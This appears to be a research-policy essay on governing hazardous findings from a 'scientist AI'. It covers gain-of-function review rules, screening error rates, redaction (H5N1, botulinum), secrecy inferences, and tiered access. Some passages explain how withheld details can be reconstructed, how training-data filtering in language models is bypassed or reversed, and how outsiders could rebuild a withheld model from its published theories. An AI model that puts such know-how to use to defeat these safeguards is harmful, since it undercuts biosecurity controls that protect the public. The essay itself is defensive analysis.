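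Staged release means showing a theory to a few experts first and to larger groups later, stopping if anyone finds a serious hazard. This makes it more likely that someone like Szilard will read the theory while the laboratory can still hold it back. The experts should come from several fields, including some that seem unrelated. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and even a rumour can help a competitor, as happened in the race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

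Repeating the review can help even after a theory is public, when delay and staged release no longer can. A theory that was safe to publish may become dangerous when a new tool appears, so the laboratory could review its published theories whenever a much stronger AI model came out or a difficult laboratory technique was automated. If a theory had become dangerous, the laboratory could hold back further work that built on it, warn the people at risk and help to develop defences. Governments could restrict materials or equipment that had become more dangerous.

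RSA encryption shows how this can work. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large enough quantum computer could break it. No such computer existed, so cryptographers had time to look for replacements. NIST began a public competition in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Many systems still have to switch, but they have had decades of warning because Shor worked out what such a computer could do before anyone could build one.

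| Precaution | What it can do before publication | What it can do once the theory is public |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Give reviewers time to work out consequences | Nothing for that theory |
| Staged release | Bring in more kinds of expertise | Nothing for that theory |
| Repeated review | Catch hazards from new tools while the theory is withheld | Guide warnings, defences and decisions about later work |
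| Prepared defences | Reduce the harm from a hazard that reviewers expect | Reduce the harm from misuse, including some that nobody foresaw |

Defences prepared before publication, such as a replacement for a particular cipher, work best when the laboratory knows what to defend against. General defences do not require that knowledge. Software that can change its cipher quickly is protected against many kinds of attack. Monitoring for unusual outbreaks can detect a pathogen that no reviewer imagined, and adaptable factories can make a vaccine against it. These defences are expensive, and no single laboratory could provide them for a whole country, so how much a laboratory can safely publish depends partly on which of them governments have already built.

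## How are findings reviewed for dual use, and can review keep up with an AI?

Dual-use review is an assessment, before research or publication, of how people could misuse a finding and what to do about it. In the United States, a review usually starts when a scientist seeks public money for work on a dangerous organism. A private company whose scientist AI produces a theory on a computer may need neither the money nor the organism, so it could publish without any outside check. Even if the company sent every theory to a fairly accurate reviewer, people would have to sort through the warnings, most of which would be false alarms.

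### The funder and the university

Suppose a university laboratory applies for a federal grant to study how a family of viruses escapes the immune system, and plans to alter some of the viruses. The application comes under a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July to end "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term means research that makes a biological agent, such as a virus or toxin, more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The definition covers seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist a vaccine, and re-creating an extinct one.

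The lead researcher first states in writing whether the project meets the definition or might meet it. Federal agencies cannot fund a project that meets it. If the project only might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits, then plan how to change the experiments to prevent the dangerous outcome. A new national board advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. If the work later produces something that may meet the definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

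Much depends on the researcher's first answer. The funding agency checks it, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, so a random audit would miss, on average, at least three-quarters of the wrong "no" answers. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reports that an earlier federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged. A panel can catch only the projects that others send it, so if researchers and agencies referred 60% of hazardous projects and the panel recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 54%.

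A researcher can also answer "no" honestly and be wrong. The policy does not count an outcome as potential if experts consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. The Australian mousepox team told its reviewers that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, so today's American rules might not have required it to refer the experiment.

### How the American rules changed

The rules that the United States Government (2024) published in May relied more on lists. A project fell into the first category if it involved a listed agent, was likely to produce one of nine outcomes, and could yield something people could misuse with little or no modification. The second category covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and had its own list of four outcomes. Universities and funding agencies reviewed projects in both categories, and a government department also reviewed those in the second.

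These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the rules, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

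| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Listed agents, plus pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Any agent that can cause disease or other specified harm |
| Outside review | Funding agency, and a department for the riskiest work | One national board |
| Purely computational work | Voluntary oversight by the institution | Not prohibited, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part |
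| Organisations without federal funds | Strongly encouraged to review their own work | The same, but failure may affect later federal funding and contracts |

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long opposed dangerous influenza experiments, approved of the change. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists can cover everything biology might produce. For example, a theory about an unlisted virus would have fallen outside the first category of the 2024 rules, but laboratory work based on it could now come under review.

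Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees under the new system. The 2025 order's suspension of federally funded work continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### Preprint servers and journals

If the funded laboratory arrives at a theory, it will probably post the paper first on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The server's staff check submissions for possible health or biosecurity risks. *Biosecurity dual use screening project proposal*, a forum post, quotes Richard Sever, one of bioRxiv's founders, as saying that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent". This check doesn't depend on a listed agent or a grant, but a screener has to notice the danger.

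arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, relies on moderators who mostly check that a paper is scholarly and in the right category. It also limits each author to two new submissions a month. At that rate, a single author would need 30 years to post as many papers as OpenAI released on one day in October. The limit controls volume, however, and a company can avoid it by using its own website. Screening has to come before posting to do much good, because arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record and does not remove it for being dangerous.

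Journals rely mostly on editors' judgement to check papers for dual use. In 2003, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, a group that included the editors of *Nature* and *PNAS* agreed on a common position, *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003). The group accepted that an editor may occasionally find that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, in which case its authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. This left each editor to weigh harm against benefit, and within months the microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines* (Falkow, 2003).

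The 2026 policy adds few binding requirements. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" examining such papers more strictly than usual. Researchers whose projects went through the national board may have agreed to warn a journal before submitting. The journal would get no such warning about a theory from a project that nobody flagged. An editor who rejected the paper could not withdraw a preprint that was already public.

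### The same theory from a company's computer

Now suppose a private company's scientist AI produces the same theory of immune escape from published data. The company has not altered any viruses or applied for a grant.

| Check | What triggers it | University laboratory | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | A federal application for work with a biological agent | Yes | No |
| Institution | Federal life-science funding | Yes | Only if the company chooses |
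| Preprint server | A submission that worries a screener | Possibly | Only if the company submits the paper |
| Journal | A submission that worries an editor or peer reviewer | Possibly | Only if the company submits the paper |

The company could publish the theory on its website without triggering any of the four. The July policy has two separate gaps: it does not cover companies without federal funds, and it does not cover a theory from a computer, which is not research with a biological agent. If Congress extended the policy only to private money, or the government extended it only to computational work, the theory would still fall outside the rules.

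The United States Government's policy addresses the use of computers in research. Its ordinary rules apply to any proposal to make a dangerous agent that a computer designed. Purely computational research is "not prohibited", even when it designs new forms of biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects.

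Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute recently had an AI model design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times. They published the work in *Science*, and the viruses pose no threat to people, as Mint reports. If the designs had been for a dangerous human virus, the July policy would have prohibited federal funding for building it, but not for designing it on a computer.

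The policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, and researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a proposal. But these provisions apply only if a project involves a biological agent. The 2024 rules at least encouraged institutions to review computational models that could directly enable the design of a new agent, regardless of who funded them. Such review was voluntary, though, and a causal theory might not have counted as such a model.

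New biosafety rules are unlikely to fill the gap. In August, NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, released a draft for comment. The draft would cover many more hazards than NIH's current guidelines, which apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, but it would still apply only to NIH-supported institutions and to research in laboratory settings.

The 2025 order also told officials to develop a strategy within 180 days for dangerous research that is not federally funded, and to propose legislation if they lacked the necessary powers. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further rules for private research as something for a working group to explore. Companies without federal funding do have one incentive to follow the July policy voluntarily, because those that ignore it may lose eligibility for future grants and contracts.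 This might influence an AI company that sells to the government, but only if it does research that the policy covers.

Firms that make DNA to order could provide a later check if a reader tried to turn the theory into a virus. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who urged Congress to make these firms screen their orders. Congress had not done so when Hindustan Times reported on the campaign that autumn. Screening works best on known dangerous sequences, and a new theory might lead to an unknown one.

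### Rules in other countries

The World Health Organization published a *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in 2022. It is broader than the American policy because it addresses governments, funders, publishers and companies, and covers the misuse of knowledge as well as laboratory accidents. It would therefore apply to the company's theory, but it is voluntary, and each country decides whether to turn it into rules.

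In the United Kingdom, major funders such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust ask applicants to consider how others might misuse their work. This question can cover a theory, and Wellcome's money is private, so the British check applies somewhat more widely than the American one, though still only to people who apply for a grant. The new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million in government funding, is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its announced tasks do not include reviewing papers before publication.

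Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that fewer than 25 countries have formal dual-use rules. A company that disliked one country's rules could publish from another.

### Ten hazards in 10,000 findings

A company could still have every theory reviewed. Suppose its scientist AI produces 10,000 findings, of which 10 are hazardous, and review catches 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

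Hazardous findings flagged: 10 × 90% = 9

Harmless findings flagged: 9,990 × 5% ≈ 500

Share of flagged findings that are hazardous: 9 / 509 ≈ 1.8%

The reviewers flag about 509 findings and miss one of the 10 hazards. Each harmless finding has a 95% chance of passing, but harmless findings outnumber hazards by so much that only one flag in 57 is correct.

Review still lowers the chance that a finding is hazardous, from 1 in 1,000 for a finding picked at random to about 1 in 9,500 for one that passed. The flagged group is also small enough for people to examine closely. However, a company might treat the first flag as final and suppress 500 harmless findings to stop nine hazardous ones.

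| Hazardous findings in 10,000 | Harmless findings wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Hazards among them | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 501 | 0.9 | 1 in 557 |
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 9 | 1 in 57 |
| 10 | 0.75% | 84 | 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 5% | 585 | 90 | 1 in 6.5 |

The results depend heavily on how common hazards are among a scientist AI's findings, which nobody knows. A company could improve the results by concentrating review on subjects where hazards are more likely. Virology might resemble the bottom row and astronomy the top one. But a hazard in a subject that nobody thought dangerous would then get the least attention.

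### Cost, delay and appeals

If fully assessing each of the 509 flagged findings took 40 hours of expert time, the total would be about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for 10 people. That is slightly more than one person-year for each of the nine hazards caught. The work would be worthwhile if one of those nine could cause a pandemic, and building a scientist AI would cost far more than paying the reviewers.

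Delay may matter more than salaries. If each flagged finding waited the 90 days that the American board normally has for a review, the 500 harmless ones would be delayed by about 123 years in total. Most of these delays would do little harm, but some of the 500 might be steps towards treatments. A queue would add to the delay, since a board that reviewed 10 findings a week would need a year to get through all those flagged.

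An appeal would correct many of the mistakes. Suppose a second group of reviewers re-examines all 509 findings, with the same error rates as the first group but independent mistakes. It would clear about 475 of the 500 harmless findings and keep the other 25 flagged. It would also confirm about eight of the nine hazards and release the other. The company would then be withholding 33 findings, about a quarter of them hazardous, and would have released roughly two hazards in total instead of one.

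The gain would be smaller if both groups were copies of one AI model, because they would share the same blind spots. Appeals would also be hard when the reason for a flag was too dangerous to share. Within a company, cleared staff could see the reason, but an outside scientist whose paper was blocked might have to appeal without knowing it.

More computers can speed up the first screening, but they do not reduce the share of hazards it misses. If the scientist AI produced 100,000 findings a year, of which 100 were hazardous, the same reviewers would flag about 5,100 and miss 10 hazards. To miss only one a year, they would have to catch 99% of the hazards. Review can therefore keep up with the number of findings while the number of missed hazards grows. This calculation also leaves out theories that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

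### How accurate are reviewers?

The rates of 90% and 5% are invented. Nobody could have measured them for a full-scale scientist AI's theories, because no such system exists yet. The evidence from 2026 concerns papers by human scientists and questions from users of language models.

Sharma and colleagues used word filters and a language model to screen about 52,000 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for dual-use research of concern. This shows that a machine can do the first reading at the scale a scientist AI might require. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a collection of that size would produce about 2,600 mistaken flags, or about 25 a week over the two years. Experts would also have to read a sample of the papers that passed to estimate how many hazards the screening had missed.

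False alarms can fall quickly once a developer works on them. The classifiers that screen requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model at first blocked many ordinary biology questions. An August update cut those mistaken blocks by about 85%, Hindustan Times reports. The same reduction in the example would lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.75% and the number of flags from 509 to 84. The comparison is loose because a question is much shorter than a theory and its purpose is often easier to see. The 85% figure also doesn't show whether the updated classifiers catch as many dangerous requests as before.

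Human experts disagree with each other, so they do not provide a clear standard to measure machines against. In 2012 the US government's biosecurity advisers split 12 to 6 on whether a journal should publish one of two disputed papers on H5N1 bird flu. Even good reviewers can be expected to disagree sometimes. In the appeal example, both groups are right about 95% of the time, yet the second disagrees with the first on more than nine in ten of the flagged findings.

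Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between reviewers. If 10 of 10,000 findings were hazardous, a reviewer who approved them all would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no hazards. A useful test would report misses and false alarms separately. It would also need many known hazards, because a reviewer who caught nine out of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

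Testers could collect more dangerous findings from the past, but a language model has probably been trained on accounts of cases like the mousepox experiment and would recognise them. Unpublished dangerous findings would make a fairer test, but whoever assembled them would have to keep them as secure as the withheld model.

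## Can a finding be published safely with its hazardous details left out?

When reviewers flag a theory as hazardous, the laboratory can suppress it, publish it in full, or redact it by publishing the finding with selected details left out. Redaction works best on details that readers cannot infer from the rest, such as a long genetic sequence. It is much less reliable for an explicit theory, because the theory's parts constrain each other, and the published parts may determine the missing one. Even if nobody can recover the detail, other researchers learn from the announcement where to search.

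### How readers can fill a gap

Suppose that X affects Y only through M and that all effects are linear, meaning that each extra unit of a cause changes its effect by the same amount. A one-unit increase in X raises M by 2 units and Y by 6. The laboratory publishes both numbers but withholds the effect of M on Y, which is the hazardous part. When effects are linear, the total effect along a path is the product of its steps:

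effect of X on Y = effect of X on M × effect of M on Y

6 = 2 × effect of M on Y

Any reader can work out by division that the withheld number is 3. The laboratory could publish less, or give ranges instead of exact figures.

| What the laboratory publishes | What readers can infer about the withheld effect |
|---|---|
| X-to-Y effect is 6, X-to-M effect is 2 | It is 3 |
| X-to-Y effect is 5 to 7, X-to-M effect is 1.5 to 2.5 | It is between 2 and about 4.7 |
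| The same 6 and 2, but X may also raise Y directly by up to 2 | It is between 2 and 3 |
| X-to-Y effect is 6, and nothing about X-to-M | It could be any number except zero |

Only the last option hides the number, but it also withholds the X-to-M effect from honest readers. It still reveals the causal structure, and someone who knows that X works through M can measure M's effect on Y in their own laboratory. To prevent this, the publisher would have to leave M out altogether, and readers would then learn that X affects Y but not why.

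Details withheld from a scientist AI's theory might be easier to reconstruct than those withheld from most theories. The design gives more weight to short theories, so the missing piece is probably short and consistent with the published parts. A reader with a capable AI model could generate candidates and rank them by the same criteria, fit and brevity.

Some withheld details are harder to reconstruct than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, describe Kalai and Vempala's 2024 distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. People can use rules to work out systematic facts, such as which of two decimals is larger, but they have to look up arbitrary ones, such as the year a novel came out. Redaction therefore protects arbitrary details better, but much of a good theory is systematic.

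A reader may also find a withheld detail by trial and error. Suppose the detail is one of a million possible compounds, and the published theory narrows the search to 1,000 of them. A laboratory that tested 10 a day would need up to 274 years to find the right one among a million, but at most 100 days to find it among 1,000. The laboratory would also know that one of the 1,000 works, which makes the search much easier to justify to its funders.

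### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both groups had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how influenza might spread between people.

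The board thought the main conclusion was important for public health, because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But it feared the details would let others make such a virus, as NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains. It therefore advised the journals to publish the conclusion without the details. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* adds that only selected scientists would have received the full information.

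*US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports a second fear, that publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses and make an accidental release more likely. Redaction might not have prevented this, since the conclusion alone could have attracted other laboratories. NSABB later noted that both groups had used well-known techniques.

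The board's advice was not binding. But the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. In February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers, and the board met again in late March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

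The majority and the minority disagreed about the facts. The majority concluded that the mutations in the revised papers did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that the mutations in Fouchier's paper did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that redaction would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

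Both sides wanted a secure way to give sensitive details to people with a legitimate need for them. NSABB called such a system a critical need but said it raised complex questions, many of them legal. Without one, redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well as attackers.

*After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day* (Devitt, 2012) reports that *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The case is poor evidence about whether redaction works. Nobody published a redacted version, so nobody had to work out what was missing, and the board changed its mind mainly because of new information about risks and benefits.

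### A toxin without its sequence

A year later, a journal did publish a redacted finding. Researchers at California's public health department had found a bacterium in an infant with botulism that seemed to make a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years. Available antitoxins did not appear to work against it. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers decided to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin, and published the rest in October 2013.

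The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database but made an exception. According to the journalist Helen Branswell, it planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier asked why the researchers had not waited until then to publish. The editors replied that other scientists needed to know about the discovery promptly. David Relman, an NSABB member who had opposed full publication of the flu papers, approved of the redaction but told *Scientific American* that he did not want such redactions to become routine for journals.

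The sequence went unpublished for about 14 months. It was a good candidate for redaction because it was largely arbitrary, so readers could not deduce its thousands of genetic letters from a description of what the toxin did. To read the sequence directly, they needed a sample of the bacterium, which vetted laboratories could get under the federal rules for dangerous agents.

Some of those laboratories then found the danger was smaller than it had seemed. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin showed that an existing antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the Californian team had used an older, weaker antitoxin. Government scientists who knew of her team's early results had already published the sequence in December 2014, CIDRAP reported the following June.

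Redaction may have delayed this discovery. Paul Keim, a former NSABB chair, pointed out that scientists had to determine the sequence again because the first team had not shared it. He argued that the team could have sent it to other researchers in confidence, which would have helped them understand the toxin and develop countermeasures. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a release date, to keep scientists from using secrecy against their competitors.

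A laboratory with a scientist AI could publish a theory without its hazardous details when the hazard lies in a sequence or a set of measured constants. This would be harder when the hazard lies in the mechanism, because explaining the theory means describing the mechanism.

### Secrecy in nuclear physics

The Nth Country Experiment tested whether outsiders could reconstruct withheld knowledge. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two recent physics PhDs, who knew nothing about weapons design, to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. A third physicist later replaced one of them. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

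Governments had kept bomb designs secret for two decades, but much of the underlying physics was public, and everyone knew that a bomb was possible. The physicists filled in what was missing, as the writer in the Progressive case tried to do a decade later. They also had help that a real programme would have lacked, because when they described an experiment they wanted to run, Livermore's specialists told them how it would turn out. Nobody built the device, so the result covers only design on paper, not the engineering that had occupied most of the staff at Los Alamos.

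Even publishing nothing can reveal information. By 1940 American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission from their journals. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked in a university library for foreign scientists' responses to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported on British atomic research.

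Some invented figures show why the journals' silence was informative. Suppose Flerov initially thought there was a 10% chance of a secret project, and that the journals had a 90% chance of falling silent if there was one and a 5% chance if there wasn't. Their silence should then have raised his estimate to about 67%.

Project and silence: 10% × 90% = 9%

No project and silence: 90% × 5% = 4.5%

Chance of a project, given silence: 9 / (9 + 4.5) ≈ 67%

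If physicists had often stopped publishing on a subject for ordinary reasons, he could have inferred less from their silence. With a 50% chance of silence even without a project, the probability of a project falls to about 17%. A laboratory could similarly hide its hazardous findings by withholding many harmless ones too, but this would leave more gaps in the literature.

Fission secrecy did hide some details. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement on graphite, a possible reactor material. German physicists made their own measurement, got a misleading result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper mattered to the German programme. The German mistake is consistent with Flerov's deduction, because a reader can infer from silence that a secret exists without learning what it is.

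### What language models can infer

AI models might notice and fill gaps as the physicists did by hand, but using far more text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models could infer a fact that never appeared in their training data but was implied by many separate pieces of it. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five unnamed ones. No single distance identified an unnamed city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked to name the cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average.

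GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which Treutlein and colleagues compared them. But both were unreliable on complex problems, and the researchers thought that models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. Both models are now long out of date, so that judgement offers little reassurance today, although the experiment does not show what current models can do.

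In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. On one type of test, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats, while their general abilities did not suffer.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of models' training data. The filtering worked better on larger models. When they removed individual words and word fragments, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. This suggests that models learn a good deal from short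 passages in otherwise harmless documents, which is a problem for anyone trying to redact a subject from the literature.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by both filtering the data and training models to suppress medical knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only data filtering. But these methods depend on the developer's cooperation, and an attacker could use a model trained without any filtering.

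The results are less encouraging in biology, where the remaining data can contain traces of what the developers removed. *ViroBench* (2026) reports that a genome model trained without any viral sequences was still competitive with other models at classifying viruses. It suggests this is because animals and other hosts have fragments of old viruses in their DNA.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared models trained without any viral proteins with models trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models were worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but they still improved with size. From the smallest model to the largest, they gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. They must have learned this from non-viral proteins.

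Filtering also offers little protection once someone has the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. With the removed data, Maiwald and colleagues could restore almost all the lost performance for less than $100 of computing.

Redacting a theory may hold up better than filtering training data did if the finding is new and only one laboratory has it, because nobody else can supply the missing part. But readers of a redacted theory have the rest of it, all of which bears on the missing part, while a filtered model has only scattered traces of a subject.

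A closer comparison is whether models can find true results that nobody has told them. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials and changes to DNA, then tested them on results newer than anything the original models had learned from. The models recovered some of these results exactly. They also produced many falsehoods, and under the paper's assumptions the expected ratio depends on p, the average probability that a plausible guess is true:

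true guesses / false guesses = p / (1 − p)

If p is 10%, a model makes nine false guesses for every true one. Someone trying to recover a redacted detail would then have a short list of guesses to test. That list could be enough when tests are quick and cheap, but much less useful when each one takes months in a specialised laboratory.

A stronger test may come from language models trained only on old text. The Decoder describes one called talkie, whose training text all dates from before 1931. Its developers want to know whether larger versions can anticipate later discoveries. If they could, the withheld half of a modern theory would be much easier to work out, since the published half would point towards it.

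### Giving the details to approved readers

Tiered access means giving the omitted details only to applicants who pass a check. NSABB said in 2012 that such a system was missing. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used tiered access for a paper in *Science* about a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Before publishing the general finding, they told the makers of the software so that the makers could improve the software. They gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent body that vets people who ask for them.

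This lets other experts check the work and build defences, which they could not do with a simple redaction. It also avoids the problem in the botulinum case, where scientists had to repeat a measurement that somebody had already made. But it doesn't stop outsiders from working out the omitted details. The DNA-screening paper suited this method because suppliers could install better software before attackers learned of the weakness.

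If each approved reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 20 readers and 63% with 100. A theory is also easier to leak than a dataset. Nobody can recite a long genetic sequence from memory, but an expert could explain a one-page theory in conversation, or accidentally reveal it by publishing work that depends on it.

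The developer of a withheld model could also let approved users consult the hazardous details through the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge out of a model's training data and putting it in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. This would give the developer the same partial control as query access.

### Proving a claim without publishing it

Scientists often publish quickly because they want credit for being first. A cryptographic commitment can give them evidence of priority while the finding stays secret. The laboratory writes the finding in a file, adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes only the fingerprint. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to make a different file with the same fingerprint. When the laboratory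 later releases the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

The random number is important because theories can be easy to guess. Without it, readers who knew everything in the file except one whole number between 1 and 1,000 could compute all 1,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

Anthropic published commitments of this kind in April 2026 for reports of software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The method suits vulnerabilities well because the finder has a good reason to withhold the report until the software's maintainers have fixed the flaw, and can release it afterwards. A hazardous theory with no fix might never be released, and the commitment would then prove nothing.

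A commitment also can't show that a finding is correct, or that the laboratory reached it independently. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, commitments could have shown who had which draft on which day, but not whether OpenAI's model had learned from someone else's draft. A dishonest laboratory could also commit to every possible answer. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so a laboratory that published 1,024 fingerprints could later reveal the right one and ignore the rest. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments a laboratory has made.

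Another option is to announce a result and publish the details later, as Anthropic did with its attack on 13 rounds of the cipher LEA. The stated reason for the delay was unfinished analysis, not danger. The researchers still wanted to establish exactly how much data the attack needs, how well it extends to 14 rounds, and why some keys are harder to recover. They said they planned to publish the full results.

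Even so, rival teams learned from the figures Anthropic did publish that a far better attack could be found. An announcement about a cipher in use would be safer without such figures, and perhaps without the cipher's name, but it would then do little to help the people who rely on the cipher.

Outsiders could check such a claim without seeing the method. Anthropic's researchers tested the attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovered it. An independent cryptographer could instead choose the key, encrypt the messages the attack needs, and ask the laboratory to find the key. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the attack succeeds and would reveal almost nothing about how it works.

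A laboratory could test a withheld causal theory in a similar way, by predicting the results of experiments that outsiders choose. This would be slower, because somebody has to run the experiments. It would also be less secure, because correct predictions are consequences of the theory, whereas a recovered key contains no information about the attack. After enough predictions, outsiders could begin to reconstruct the theory, just as the 3 could be worked out from the 6 and the 2.

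## Can published theories be used to rebuild the withheld model?

Published theories could let outsiders rebuild part of a scientist AI. With enough theories and computing power, they could train their own inference machine for the subjects the theories cover. The part that generates theories would be harder to copy, although records of the model's reasoning would help outsiders do it. Attempts to copy AI systems in Go and protein science show that well-resourced groups can match or nearly match the originals once they know the method.

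### Training a copy on simulated data

A scientist AI's world model has to learn from observations, but Bengio and colleagues say its inference machine could in principle learn entirely from data simulated with the world model's theories. A laboratory that publishes its leading theories therefore reveals much of what it needed real data to find.

Simulating data from a theory is easy because the simulation runs from cause to effect. Suppose that, according to a theory, it rains on 20% of days, and grass gets wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Simulating 1,000 days would produce about 200 rainy days, 180 with wet grass, and 800 dry days, 80 with wet grass. It rained on 180 of the 260 days with wet grass, or 69%. A neural network trained on enough simulated days would learn to estimate a 69% chance that it rained when the grass is wet, without anyone having calculated from effect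 to cause.

The same method works for the invented theory with 50 yes-or-no variables. Answering one question about it by brute force could mean adding up 2^48 combinations, but simulating one case takes only 50 random choices. A computer making a billion choices per second could simulate 20 million cases per second. The copier would hide some of the values in each case and train a network to predict them from the rest.

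But the copy could be only as good as the theory. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on simulations can amplify rare errors in a theory, leading a system to discover "false treasures" that do not really exist. An example would be a drug that works only in the simulation. Their remedy is to average over many theories, which someone copying the model from a single published theory could not do.

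### What a copier would still lack

| What the laboratory keeps | Effect on the copy | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected theories | The copier may waste time on ideas that the model has already ruled out | Testing candidates against public data |
| Weights of the rival theories | Overconfident answers | Scoring the rivals by fit and brevity |
| Theory generator | No new theories when new data arrive | A language model trained on published theories |
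| Training method | More failed attempts and wasted computing | Published papers on the design |

The substitutes vary in quality. Anyone can read the formula for weighting theories, but applying it to a complicated theory may require an inference machine, which the copier is still trying to build. The training method is only partly public. For example, one step turns raw text into usable data, and Bengio and colleagues specify what that step must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

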